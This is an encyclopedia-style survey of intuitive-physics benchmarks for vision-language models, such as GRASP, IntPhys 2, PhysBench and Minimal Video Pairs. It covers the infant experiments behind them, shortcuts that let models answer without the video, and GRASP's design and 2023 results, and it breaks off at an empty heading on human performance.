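# Intuitive-physics benchmarks for vision-language models, such as GRASP and IntPhys 2

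## Intuitive physics and the infant experiments behind the tests

Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations that people have, without calculation, about how objects behave. To test a computer system for it, a researcher might show it a ten-second video in which a ball rolls across a table and passes behind a screen, then the screen lifts and the ball is gone. The researcher asks the system whether this could have happened, and almost any adult would say no.

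Since 2018, several research groups have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, from hundreds or thousands of such videos. Most of the videos come from a game engine or a physics simulator. Two of these benchmarks, *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) and *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), target vision-language models, which are language models that also take images or video as input.

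A vision-language model processes video in stages. Software first picks a limited number of still frames (frame sampling), because the language model can take in only so much at once. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, then turns each frame into a list of vectors, typically one for each small square of the image. A projection layer, a small trained connector, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and generates its answer. Video-ChatGPT, one of the first models that Jassim and colleagues tested, joins an encoder called CLIP to a language model called Vicuna in this way.

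Frame sampling matters a good deal in physics tests. A GRASP video lasts ten seconds at 50 frames per second. If the software keeps eight of these 500 frames, evenly spaced, they are more than a second apart, and a ball can vanish or change direction between them. A wrong answer may then come mostly from the sampling rather than from the model's grasp of objects.

### The rotating screen

The idea of contrasting a possible event with an impossible one comes from research on babies, who cannot answer questions. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just watched someone cover. He concluded that for them a hidden object no longer exists. But getting the toy takes two coordinated actions, and a baby might know the toy is there but be unable to coordinate them. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*,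 Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) devised a test that required infants only to look.

Twenty-one infants, on average a little over five months old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor. It swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and back. The experimenters repeated this until the infant grew bored, which they defined as a drop of at least half in looking time over three consecutive trials. Psychologists call this phase habituation. In a looser version, familiarisation, every infant gets the same number of trials. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen.

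In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box stood, and when it returned the box was there again, intact. A one-way mirror and two identical stages created the illusion. Each infant saw the two events alternately, up to three times each, while observers who could not see the stage recorded how long the infant looked.

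In all three pairs of trials, the infants looked longer at the full swing, which was impossible with the box in the way. Novelty alone would have led them to look longer at the short swing, because they had already seen the full one. Another 22 infants saw the same two swings with the box off to one side, where both were possible. They showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to go on existing and to stop a screen. This method, called violation of expectation, measures differences in looking time.

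In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) tested infants with falling and rolling balls. Four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen. The experimenters then put a surface in the ball's path, dropped the ball again and removed the screen. The infants looked longer when the ball lay below the surface, where it had landed before, than when it rested on top. Infants of two and a half months also looked longer when a ball appeared to have rolled through a barrier. But four-month-olds looked no longer at a ball left hanging in midair than at one that had landed.

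In *Early knowledge of object motion* (1994), Spelke, Katz and colleagues found a similar gap between principles. Six-month-olds inferred that a hidden object's path would be connected and unobstructed, but they did not appear to expect it to be smooth. That expectation was only beginning to emerge at eight and ten months. The phrase "infant-level physics" is therefore loose, since infants' expectations vary with the principle and with age. Results for a single principle can also depend on the set-up. In another experiment, babies of four and a half months did look longer at a box that stayed in midair after a hand let go of it.

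### The dispute over looking time

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, proposed a more ordinary explanation for the drawbridge result. Infants sometimes prefer what is new, but they prefer what is familiar until they have finished taking it in. The 180-degree swing was both impossible and familiar, so surprise at the impossible and a preference for the familiar both predict that infants will look at it longer.

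In their model, looking time starts from a general level L. It rises by CS if the swing differs from the one in the habituation phase and falls by CS if it is the same. CB works the same way for the presence of the box. Looking time also rises by P if the event is impossible and falls by P if it is possible. After habituation to the full swing without a box, looking time is L − CS + CB + P for the impossible event and L + CS + CB − P for the possible one, a difference of 2P − 2CS. Longer looking at the impossible event therefore shows only that P is greater than CS. This could be because P is positive (surprise), or because P is zero and CS is negative (a preference for the familiar swing).

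To separate the effects of novelty, familiarity and impossibility, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events and tested all of them on four. Preferences for the new and the familiar accounted for the looking times, with no role for impossibility. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as this explanation predicts.

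Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) give the fullest reply in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, though they acknowledge that their review is not theory-neutral (Baillargeon helped to invent the method). They point out that in the control groups, where the box was out of the way, the familiar swing drew no lasting extra attention. They also cite a later drawbridge study of infants aged three and a half months. Those who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who had not habituated looked equally at both events, the reverse of what a familiarity preference would produce. Some experiments also have no habituation phase, so no event has been made familiar to the infants beforehand.

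In their most persuasive case, a tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen with a window high up in it, and fails to appear in the window. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappeared if the infants had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, since two rabbits would explain the event. This is hard to explain as a response to surface features alone, because the test events had not changed.

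*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of infants' expectations about objects and people's actions, covering 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at events that were only visually new than at familiar ones. Both effects are small and similar in size (0.29 and 0.24 in standardised units).

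However, the two responses depend on different factors. The response to unexpected events was smaller in older infants, while the response to visual newness was larger after full habituation. This difference makes it harder to argue that the response to unexpected events is just a response to visual newness. Kunin and colleagues also checked for publication bias in two ways. One check suggested that weak results were missing from the literature on unexpected events, and the other showed no sign of bias.

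Researchers still disagree about whether looking time shows what infants know. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) answers "not anymore", because researchers cannot know in advance which features of a scene a baby takes in and so must make too many assumptions to infer knowledge from looking time. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the method as an important tool that thousands of studies have used. Other measures do not always agree with looking time. In a study of pupil size, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, the 10-month-olds gave no sign of expecting anything about a hidden object.

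*Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) adapted the 1992 falling-ball test for two-year-olds, who had to predict where the ball would be. They failed, although children of that age can already find an object after it has been moved out of sight. Defenders of the infant findings answer that acting on an expectation demands more than having one. If so, a test that measures surprise and a test that requires an answer can give different results for the same child, and there is no obvious reason why this would not also apply to machines.

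The infant dispute does not directly undermine the machine benchmarks, because their correct answers come from physics and they compare models with human adults. It is still a reason to interpret the scores cautiously. Margoni and colleagues themselves hold that the method shows only whether infants have an expectation, and that a bigger gap in looking time does not mean a stronger expectation.

### Eight principles

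The benchmarks test principles taken from this research. GRASP covers eight, and IntPhys 2 covers the first four below. Each example describes a violation of the principle.

- Permanence: an object continues to exist while something hides it. The ball behind the screen is gone when the screen lifts.
- Continuity: an object moves along one connected path. A ball goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.
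- Solidity: two solid objects cannot occupy the same space. A ball rolls through a brick.
- Immutability, which Jassim and colleagues call unchangeableness: an object does not spontaneously change its size, shape or colour. A cube goes behind a screen and a sphere comes out.
- Gravity: an object with nothing under it moves downward. A ball rolls off the edge of a table and carries on at the same height.
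- Support: an object is stable on a platform and loses its stability off it. A box stays level with nearly its whole base over the edge.
- Collision: a moving object displaces what it hits. A heavy ball strikes a light block, and the block does not budge.
- Inertia: an object does not alter its motion by itself. A ball rolling across a bare table turns a sharp corner.

The principles overlap in practice. If a ball rolls towards a barrier behind a screen and turns up on the far side, it may have passed through the barrier, which violates solidity, or jumped past it, which violates continuity. Jassim and colleagues therefore count this test under more than one principle. Spelke and colleagues treat solidity and continuity as two halves of one principle.

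### From infants to vision models

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) applied the method to machines in *IntPhys 2019* (the title of a later revision). Their benchmark, the earliest covered in the survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), tests object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. The system being tested must give each video a single plausibility score, which requires no language.

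The main contribution of IntPhys was the quadruplet, a set of four matched videos that serves the same purpose as control groups in infant experiments. For example, a scene starts with one or two objects, a screen rises and falls in front of them, and the scene ends with one or two objects. The four combinations give two possible videos, in which the number of objects stays the same, and two impossible ones, in which it changes. Both pairs contain exactly the same frames, so a system can't identify the impossible videos from any single frame and has to connect what came before the screen with what came after.

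Riochet and colleagues scored systems in two ways. Relative error is the share of matched sets in which the impossible videos together got a higher plausibility score than the possible ones. Absolute error pools all the videos and measures how often a random impossible one outscores a random possible one. Guessing gives 50% on both measures.

They trained two baseline networks to predict later frames, using 15,000 videos of only possible events, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an event was implausible. On permanence, the better network had a relative error of 7% when the object appeared or vanished in plain view and 52% when this happened behind an occluder (anything that hides an object from view for part of a video). Its absolute errors were 37% and 50%, respectively. Paid online volunteers, who rated videos one at a time, got 18% wrong in plain view and 30% wrong behind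 an occluder. On continuity behind an occluder they got 47% wrong, so the test was also hard for people, at least when they rated 40 videos in about seven minutes. Bordes and colleagues (2025) report that V-JEPA, a model trained to fill in missing parts of video, reached 98% accuracy on the benchmark.

Three later projects widened the approach. In 2019, Smith and colleagues introduced ADEPT, a model that turns each frame into a rough list of objects, runs them forward in a physics simulator and gives a high surprise score when the next frame is improbable. They compared these scores with people's ratings of the same scenes. In 2022, Piloto and colleagues published Physical Concepts, a set of simulated videos covering five concepts, along with a model that tracks objects separately. It did better than similar models that do not. The same year, Weihs and colleagues added real footage with InfLevel,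 which pairs simulated scenes with filmed set-ups modelled on the infant experiments. They measured how unusual the impossible videos were to models trained to recognise actions. According to Bordes and colleagues, this test yielded no evidence of understanding.

All four projects were aimed at vision models without language. Riochet and colleagues acknowledged that a system might have superb physical understanding by their measure and still fail to connect it with words. An experimenter can ask a vision-language model directly whether a video is plausible, as Jassim and colleagues do. This removes the need to infer surprise from prediction errors, but a wrong answer may mean that the model misjudged the physics, misread the scene or mishandled the question.

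## How simulated scenes differ from written and still-image physics questions

A correct answer can be misleading because the model may not have needed the video to give it. It may have read thousands of sentences in which balls bounce off walls, or it may have picked the right option because the others were silly. How easily this happens depends on how researchers build the item. The table below shows one event, a ball rolling towards a wall, as five kinds of item found in physics benchmarks.

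| Kind of item | The ball and the wall |
|---|---|
| Written commonsense question | "The ball rolled into the wall." Which effect is more likely: "The ball bounced back" or "The ball rolled faster"? |
| Exam problem with a diagram | A diagram shows a ball 6 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The ball rebounds at 80% of its speed. How many seconds pass before it is back where it started? |
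| Still photograph | Someone is holding a ball at the top of a ramp. At the bottom is a wall with a gap in it. If the person lets go, will the ball hit the wall or go through the gap? |
| Mixed image and video set | A clip stops while the ball is still rolling. What will the ball hit first: the wall, the chair, the box or the lamp? |
| Simulated event | A wall stands on a table. A screen comes up in front of it, the ball rolls in behind the screen, and the screen drops. The ball is now on the far side of the wall. Is its path plausible? |

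### What each item takes to solve

Written physics questions use only words and follow the pattern of the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a set of short cause-and-effect questions that Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele ran as a shared task for language software in 2012. Jassim and colleagues discuss a COPA item that begins "I poured water into the glass" and offers two possible effects, "The water quenched my thirst" and "The glass became full." They argue that a model can answer correctly by matching the sentence to similar pairs in its training text, without knowing how water looks or behaves. This is a deliberately conservative reading, since a model that has learned the right text patterns has learned something true about glasses. But the item doesn't test whether the model could apply that knowledge to a glass in a video.

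PIQA, which Bisk, Zellers and colleagues published in 2020, pairs everyday goals with two ways of reaching each one. For example, the goal might be to stop a ball before it gets to the wall, by putting either a brick or a paper napkin in its path. These questions are harder to solve from familiar sentences, because people seldom write down that napkins don't stop balls. But the solver still works entirely in words and never has to find the ball or see where it is going.

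Exam problems require calculation. *PhyX* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 questions with pictures from six fields of physics, such as mechanics and optics. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 problems, some at olympiad level, in which the solver has to derive a formula. The ball problem in the table is much easier but has the same form. The ball reaches the wall after 2 seconds, comes back at 2.4 metres per second and needs another 2.5 seconds, for a total of 4.5 seconds. The diagram gives the numbers and the text describes the bounce. Solving the problem requires arithmetic, and everyday experience with balls is neither necessary nor sufficient. Language models are now strong at problems of this kind.

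A photograph can require something closer to intuitive physics. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues showed models photographs of wooden block towers and asked about simple features, such as the background colour and the number of blocks, and whether each tower was stable. Most of the models named the colour correctly, but none matched people on the physics. The pictures are still, but the positions of the blocks show everything needed to work out what gravity will do next. The photograph in the table includes a ramp because a still picture of a ball on a flat floor doesn't show which way the ball is going, or whether it is moving at all.

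*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these formats. It has 10,002 four-option questions about photographs, videos and mixtures of the two, which the team took from the web, filmed or made in a simulator. The questions cover four areas: properties of objects (such as mass and stiffness), relations between objects (such as distance and speed), the scene (such as light, camera position and temperature) and dynamics (such as collisions, throwing and fluids). The ball item in the table belongs to dynamics.

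Chow and colleagues tested 75 models on PhysBench. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, got 49.5% right, compared with 95.9% for people and 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 64.8% on relations, 47.0% on dynamics and 30.2% on the scene, where many questions concern the light or the camera rather than how objects behave. A PhysBench average is therefore a poor guide to whether a model expects balls to stop at walls. Expert annotators sorted the mistakes on 500 questions by cause and attributed 37% of GPT-4o's errors to misperceiving the image or video and 34% to missing knowledge.

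To judge the simulated event, the solver has to notice the wall before the screen covers it, remember it, follow the ball and see that it has ended up on the wrong side. The last frame, a ball lying beyond a wall, is ordinary on its own. The question's wording doesn't reveal the answer either, because the same question accompanies a second video in which the ball stays on the near side.

The useful distinction is whether the answer depends on working out what particular objects will do or have done, rather than whether the question uses a still image or a video. The tower photograph and the simulated ball both require this, so they have more in common with each other than with the exam problem. Some collision tests also use a single image, and many video questions ("What colour is the ball?") can be answered from one frame.

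### Answering without watching

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, measured how often the video is unnecessary. They sampled up to 300 questions from each of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, most of them not about physics. The reference score came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered with 32 frames of each video. They then ran "attacks", which used models or simple statistical rules to answer with much less information. A benchmark "breaks" at the first stage where an attack comes within five percentage points of the reference score.

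| What the attacker receives | Benchmarks that break at this stage |
|---|---|
| The answer options alone | 17 |
| The options and the question | 13 |
| Other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of the frames | 27 |
| The frames in shuffled order, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None of these is enough | 38 |

On 35 of the 115 benchmarks, an attacker that saw no frames did about as well as a model that had the video. In the ball item, for example, nobody would need the clip if the options were the wall, the ceiling, the moon and the sea. The problem is getting worse, as 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 broke without any visual input, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now help to write many questions, leave patterns that other language models can detect.

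A benchmark can be broken even when its text doesn't give the answer away. In many of the cases where the attacker broke a benchmark using only the answer options, the reference model scored close to chance, so a low score was enough. Those tests may be too hard for the model with the video.

A single frame can also give away the answer. If the clip of the ball runs until the ball touches the wall, a frame from the end shows what it will hit. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) reported surprisingly good results on video question answering from a model trained on single frames, and attributed them to benchmarks' bias towards static objects and scenes. More recently, Song and colleagues found that shuffling the frames preserved a median of 96% of full-video accuracy on the 51 benchmarks where they could test it. Such a result would be a serious flaw in a physics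 test, since clips of a ball approaching a wall and rebounding from it can contain the same frames in a different order.

A model's score on MVBench, a popular general benchmark, doesn't show how much the model relied on the video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the benchmark as biased towards the appearance of single frames. In *TempCore* (2025), the text-only language model Qwen3-8B got 37.3% on 300 MVBench questions, and its video-capable relative Qwen3-VL-8B got 39.3% without any frames. The questions have 3.7 options on average, so guessing would get a little over a quarter right. But a panel of eight vision-language models averaged only 29.1% without frames, so the ability to answer without the video varies a good deal between models.

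*Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) compares three models on 462 MVBench questions. InternVL2-8B was clearly more accurate than the other two on the real videos, but the three were statistically indistinguishable when a black screen replaced each video. Its lead therefore came from the video, which could not have been determined from the ordinary scores alone.

A model's score can also depend on how often each option is correct. If the correct option is most often B, a model that prefers B scores higher. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) describes a test for such preferences that makes all the options identical, so that any preference can come only from an option's label or position. Song and colleagues instead put the options in eight different orders and found that the model Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on a median of 37% of questions. On yes-or-no tests, a model with a similar bias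 answers "yes" to every question.

PhysBench is harder to answer without the visuals than many of these tests. Chow and colleagues removed questions that common sense alone could settle, and when they prompted GPT-4o to reason purely in language, its dynamics score fell from 46.9% to 33.6%. However, three open models did about as well with a single frame as with many. One frame may often be enough, or the models may be unable to use the extra frames. The researchers favour the second explanation, but this comparison alone can't show which is right.

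One remedy is to require a model to identify when and where in the video the event takes place, in addition to answering the question. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) introduces a physics benchmark that does this. For the ball, the model would have to give the moment of contact and the spot on the wall. Another remedy is to change the videos so that a model cannot score well without using them.

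### Minimal Video Pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili et al., 2025) takes this second route. Its benchmark, usually called Minimal Video Pairs or MVP, has about 55,000 multiple-choice items from nine sources, including first-person footage, robot recordings and intuitive-physics tests from cognitive science. Each video is paired with a nearly identical one that has the same question but the opposite answer. For example, the question for both might be "Which way does the ball go after it hits the wall?", with the ball bouncing left in one video and right in the other. Software paired the videos automatically, according to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark.

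A model earns credit for a pair only if it gets both videos right, answering "left" for one and "right" for the other. A model that ignores the videos and answers "left" with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 25%, when it guesses evenly, and falls to zero when it always answers "left", which would score 50% under ordinary scoring. A preference for one answer therefore pushes the score below chance here, though it could go unnoticed or even help in an ordinary test.

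As of June 2025, people scored 92.9% and the best open-source model scored 40.2%. A pair of videos counts as correct only if both answers are right, so these scores are lower than they would be if each video were scored separately. If errors on the two videos were independent, the model would get about 63% of single videos right and people about 96%. The model is above chance by either measure but far below people.

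Pairing does not remove every shortcut. Answering from a single frame fails only if that frame looks the same in both videos, and two real clips matched by a program will usually also differ in some small way that doesn't affect the correct answer. Some MVP questions are not about whether events are possible. For a study of physical plausibility, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) kept only the intuitive-physics items whose two options could stand for "yes" and "no".

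This type of test is still hard for stronger models. In *TimeBlind* (2026), the two videos in each pair show the same objects and background and differ only in what happens over time, such as whether a door opens or closes. The evaluation covered more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best scored 48.2% on the strictest metric, which requires a model to reliably tell the two videos apart. People scored 98.2%.

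Models may fail such pairs partly because they don't use information about playing speed that their video encoders capture. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a vision-language model on 540 three-option questions about relative speed. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, identified the right answer from the video encoder's output 86.7% of the time. The full model, trained in the usual way on captions and questions, scored 33.7%, no better than guessing, and gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time.

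Kim and colleagues think this comes from training. A caption mentions only a few things about a clip, and a model can usually match them without attending to how the scene changes. The encoder matters too. One that handles each frame separately produces the same vectors for a clip played backwards, only in reverse order. No single vector records whether a ball is approaching a wall or leaving it, so the language model has to work that out from the order of the vectors.

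### Advantages and costs of simulation

With a simulator, researchers can build such pairs instead of searching for them. Whoever programs the scene decides whether the wall is solid, so the correct answer is known. Chow and colleagues, by contrast, spent 4,000 hours annotating PhysBench, because somebody had to check what happened in each real clip and which rule explained it.

A programmer can also change one thing in a simulated scene and leave everything else alone. The paired videos in IntPhys 2 match pixel for pixel, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out, and they avoid the visual traces left by stitching clips together. The quadruplets of the original IntPhys rely on the same control. For example, if the programmer removes a wall, a ball can reach the far side.

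Impossible events are also far easier to make in a simulator. A real ball cannot pass through a wall, so researchers working without a simulator have to stage a trick, as Baillargeon and colleagues did with their rotating screen, or edit the film. In a game engine, the programmer can switch off the collision.

Newly made scenes have another advantage over public text, because a model can't have seen them in its training data, whereas it may have seen COPA's sentences or discussions of them. This advantage weakens once the videos and their answers are online, but Jassim and colleagues also released the source code of their scenes so that others can alter them and produce new ones.

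Simulated scenes look artificial. Jassim and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the models' poor scores on GRASP, because the models had trained mostly on real footage. They still defend using simulation, arguing that a model that understands objects should be able to handle a bare table and a plain ball. That is a reasonable standard for success, but failures are harder to interpret, since a model might expect real balls to stop at real walls and still misread a simulated version. They would like to compare the results with controlled footage of real events, which they say is difficult to produce.

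Simulated tests also cover a limited range of physics. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier simulation-based questions as narrow and uses real scenes, with questions about what would happen if somebody acted differently. GRASP's eight principles mostly concern rigid balls and blocks. PhysBench includes liquids, heat and elasticity, and *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* covers friction, deformation and changes of state. A model could pass every test with a rigid ball and a wall but fail to predict what happens when the ball is made of wet clay. Broader tests, however, make it harder to tell why a model got an answer right.

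Much of the narrowness comes from the work of building scenes. Researchers design each set-up by hand, then use a computer to vary the colours, textures, camera angles and speeds, so hundreds of videos may show the same sequence of events. Benchmarks made from existing footage are repetitive too. In Song and colleagues' audit, a sample of 200 questions had, at the median, about as much variety as 32 fully distinct ones. A high score on thousands of videos may therefore reflect skill at only a few situations.

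Finally, an impossible event can be odd in ways unrelated to physics. When a ball jumps from one side of a wall to the other, the motion on the screen also differs from anything in normal footage. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* raises this as another explanation for the "surprise" that the video model V-JEPA registers at teleporting objects. To separate the two explanations, the researchers altered videos from GRASP and IntPhys, for instance by flipping them left to right or upside down. A left-right flip leaves the physics intact, but an upside-down flip turns an ordinary fall into an object rising with nothing to lift it, although its motion is as smooth as before.

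## GRASP, which tests perception first and physics second

GRASP has two levels so that researchers can tell failures of perception from failures of physical reasoning. Level 1 contains simple questions about what a video shows, and Level 2 contains questions about whether the events in it are physically plausible. If a model accepts a video as plausible when a ball has ended up on the wrong side of a wall, it may not have learned that walls block balls, or it may have failed to detect the wall in the frames it received. Jassim and colleagues released the benchmark in 2023 and presented it at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in 2024.

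### Level 1: what is on the table

Level 1 measures what Jassim and colleagues call grounding, the ability to match words to things in a scene. They built the scenes in Unity, a widely used game engine, and most of them show a table with a few plain objects on it. There are six tests with 128 videos each:

- Shape: the object is a cube or a sphere.
- Colour: a sphere is black, blue, green or red.
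- Movement: a ball rolls or stays still.
- Direction: a ball rolls forward, backward, left or right.
- Position: a ball lies to the left or right of a barrier.
- Ordering: two to four different balls or cubes stand on the table in some order.

Only the movement and direction tests need video. Jassim and colleagues also made videos for the other four so that both levels would have the same format.

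The questions come in two forms. In the yes-or-no form, the model gets a video and a statement about it, such as a list of the objects from left to right, and must say whether the statement is true. The false statements in the ordering test name the right objects in the wrong order, so a model can't reject them just by finding a named object that isn't in the video. In the open form, the model answers a question such as "Which direction is the ball rolling?" Guessing scores 50% on every yes-or-no test. On the open questions, it scores 50% for shape and position and 25% for colour and direction, which have four possible answers each.

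Level 2 scenes use the same balls, barriers and movements. To judge whether a ball should be lying beyond a barrier, a model must first see which side of the barrier the ball is on, which the position test measures. If a model fails that test, its Level 2 answers are uninformative, because a wrong answer may come from misreading the scene and a right one is probably luck.

Passing Level 1 is less conclusive, because no object goes behind a screen and no question requires remembering something that has gone out of view. A model could get every colour and direction right and still lose track of a hidden ball, which is more a problem of memory or tracking than of physics. Jassim and colleagues set no pass mark for Level 1 and call for additional perception tests to make the analysis more detailed.

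### Level 2: sixteen scenes

Level 2 has 16 tests, which Jassim and colleagues adapted from developmental psychology. For example, the test in which a plank swings through a solid object comes from the rotating-screen experiment of Baillargeon and colleagues, and the one in which a ball drops through a floor comes from the falling-ball experiments of the 1990s. Each test has 128 plausible and 128 implausible videos, for a total of 4,096.

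| Principle | What happens in the implausible version |
|---|---|
| Unchangeableness | A screen briefly hides several objects, and one of them then has a new shape or colour |
| Unchangeableness | A ball rolls behind a screen and comes out in a different colour |
| Permanence | One screen covers a cube, and a rod then pushes the cube out from behind another |
| Permanence | A ball passes behind a screen with a low middle section and never shows above it, although the ball is taller than that section |
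| Permanence | A plank swings right over until it lies flat where a solid object was standing |
| Solidity and continuity | A ball rolls behind a screen and ends up at the second of two walls in its path |
| Solidity and continuity | A ball drops behind a screen and ends up underneath a solid floor |
| Continuity | A ball rolls under a cover and ends up in a corner that a plank has closed off |
| Continuity and gravity | A ball rolls along a shelf behind a screen and ends up beyond a gap it should have fallen through |
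| Gravity | A ball rolls up a ramp without slowing down |
| Gravity and inertia | A ball falls behind a screen and ends up hovering above the surface |
| Gravity and inertia | A ball rolls off an edge and drops straight down |
| Gravity and support | A box stays level with more than half of it over an edge |
| Inertia | A ball bounces off a wall and comes back on the side it came from |
| Inertia | A ball rolls under a cover towards one corner and ends up in the other |
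| Collision | A rolling ball hits another of the same weight, which does not move |

There are five tests for gravity, four each for continuity and inertia, three for permanence, two each for solidity and unchangeableness, and one each for support and collision. These add up to 22, not 16, because six of the tests count towards two principles.

In the two-walls test, for example, a ball rolls along a flat plank towards two walls, one behind the other. A screen hides all but the tops of the walls. The ball disappears behind the screen, which a mechanism removes after a short wait. The ball is then resting against the first wall in the plausible video and against the second in the implausible one. To see that the implausible outcome is wrong, a viewer has to infer from the visible tops that the first wall reaches down to the plank. Since the screen hides how the ball got past that wall, the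 test counts towards both solidity and continuity.

The labels involve some judgement. The closed-off corner in the table counts towards continuity only, although a ball could equally have got there by passing through the plank. Scores for single principles are therefore less precise than they look, and the support and collision scores each come from one scene.

The bounce test, which concerns inertia, uses no screen. A white line runs down the middle of a flat surface to a wall at the far end. The ball starts to one side of the line, rolls diagonally and hits the wall where the line meets it. In the plausible video, it bounces off to the other side of the line at the angle it arrived. In the implausible one, it comes back on the side it started from, at the same angle. The viewer has to notice that the ball bounced the wrong way, because nothing vanishes or passes through anything else.

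### The questions, the randomising and the screens

All Level 2 questions follow one template. Jassim and colleagues tell the model that the video comes from a simulator and ask whether one aspect of it, usually the ball's path or final position, is plausible given how objects behave on Earth. In the collision test, they ask about the interaction between the two balls and add that the balls have the same mass. They instruct the model to judge the events, ignore the quality of the simulation and answer only yes or no.

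The wording directs the model to the right object, which makes the task easier than spotting a violation unprompted. Within a test, the question stays the same and the video changes, whereas Level 1 pairs the same video with different questions.

The program that generates the videos randomises colours, textures, camera angles, speeds and the delay before the action starts. In some tests it also varies the tilt of a ramp, the size of a gap, or whether the ball comes from the left or right.

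Jassim and colleagues use occluders so that a model has to use the whole video. In 11 of the 16 tests, something hides the crucial moment, and the other five take place in plain view. In the support test, a single late frame is enough, because a box hanging more than halfway over an edge looks wrong in a still picture.

GRASP also controls its videos less tightly than the original IntPhys, where the possible and impossible videos contain the same frames. In GRASP's low-screen test, the screen is lower in the implausible version than in the plausible one. This difference doesn't help someone who hasn't seen GRASP's answers judge whether the ball's path is plausible, but a classifier trained on those answers could learn to rely on the screen's height and ignore the ball.

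Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such surface differences in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, where they ran untrained networks with random weights on pairs of GRASP videos. On average, these networks picked out the implausible video 54% to 58% of the time for permanence, continuity, support, gravity and inertia. Some of the excess over 50% may come from choosing the best-performing setting for each principle, but the same procedure gave only 51% to 52% on IntPhys. A score of 55% on GRASP pairs is therefore weak evidence of intuitive physics.

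### What the 2023 models scored

Jassim and colleagues tested seven versions of four vision-language models from 2023: three of Video-LLaMA, two of PandaGPT, and one each of VTimeLLM and Video-ChatGPT. Each version had 7 or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers asked each question three times and marked an answer to a yes-or-no question wrong if it didn't begin with "yes" or "no".

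The researchers also tried different prompts on Level 1. In one, the model answered an open question about the video before the yes-or-no question, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven versions.

| Level 1 test | Yes or no, asked directly | Yes or no, after an open question | Open question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 48–50% | 34–81% | 14–87% |
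| Colour | 50–52% | 50–84% | 70–93% |
| Movement | 35–50% | 36–50% | not used |
| Direction | 46–50% | 45–51% | 11–27% |
| Position | 48–50% | 47–51% | 0–50% |
| Ordering | 50% | 49–51% | not used |

When asked directly, the models performed at chance on everything. PandaGPT and VTimeLLM answered "yes" whatever the video showed, and Video-LLaMA also tended to answer "yes". When the models were asked an open question first, accuracy rose well above chance on colour for six of the seven versions and on shape for five. Those six had therefore picked up the ball's colour, even though their answers to the direct question didn't show it. Giving the models a worked example beforehand made their results worse, because they tended to repeat the example's answer.

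No prompting method helped with movement, direction, position or ordering, which a model needs to follow a ball towards a wall. A model can identify colour from any single frame, but colour matters in only two of the Level 2 tests.

On Level 2, all seven versions scored at or below 50%, and changing the prompt made no difference. Video-LLaMA fell well below 50% because many of its answers did not begin with "yes" or "no". For example, a model that gives an unusable answer to one question in five and guesses on the rest scores 80% of 50%, or 40%. Such a score reflects a failure to follow instructions and is not evidence that the model had its physics backwards.

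Given GRASP's design, these Level 2 scores reveal very little about intuitive physics, because the models could not reliably report which way a ball was rolling. Jassim and colleagues say the Level 2 failure is unsurprising for this reason. The 2023 results do show that these models could not interpret simple simulated scenes.

### How people did

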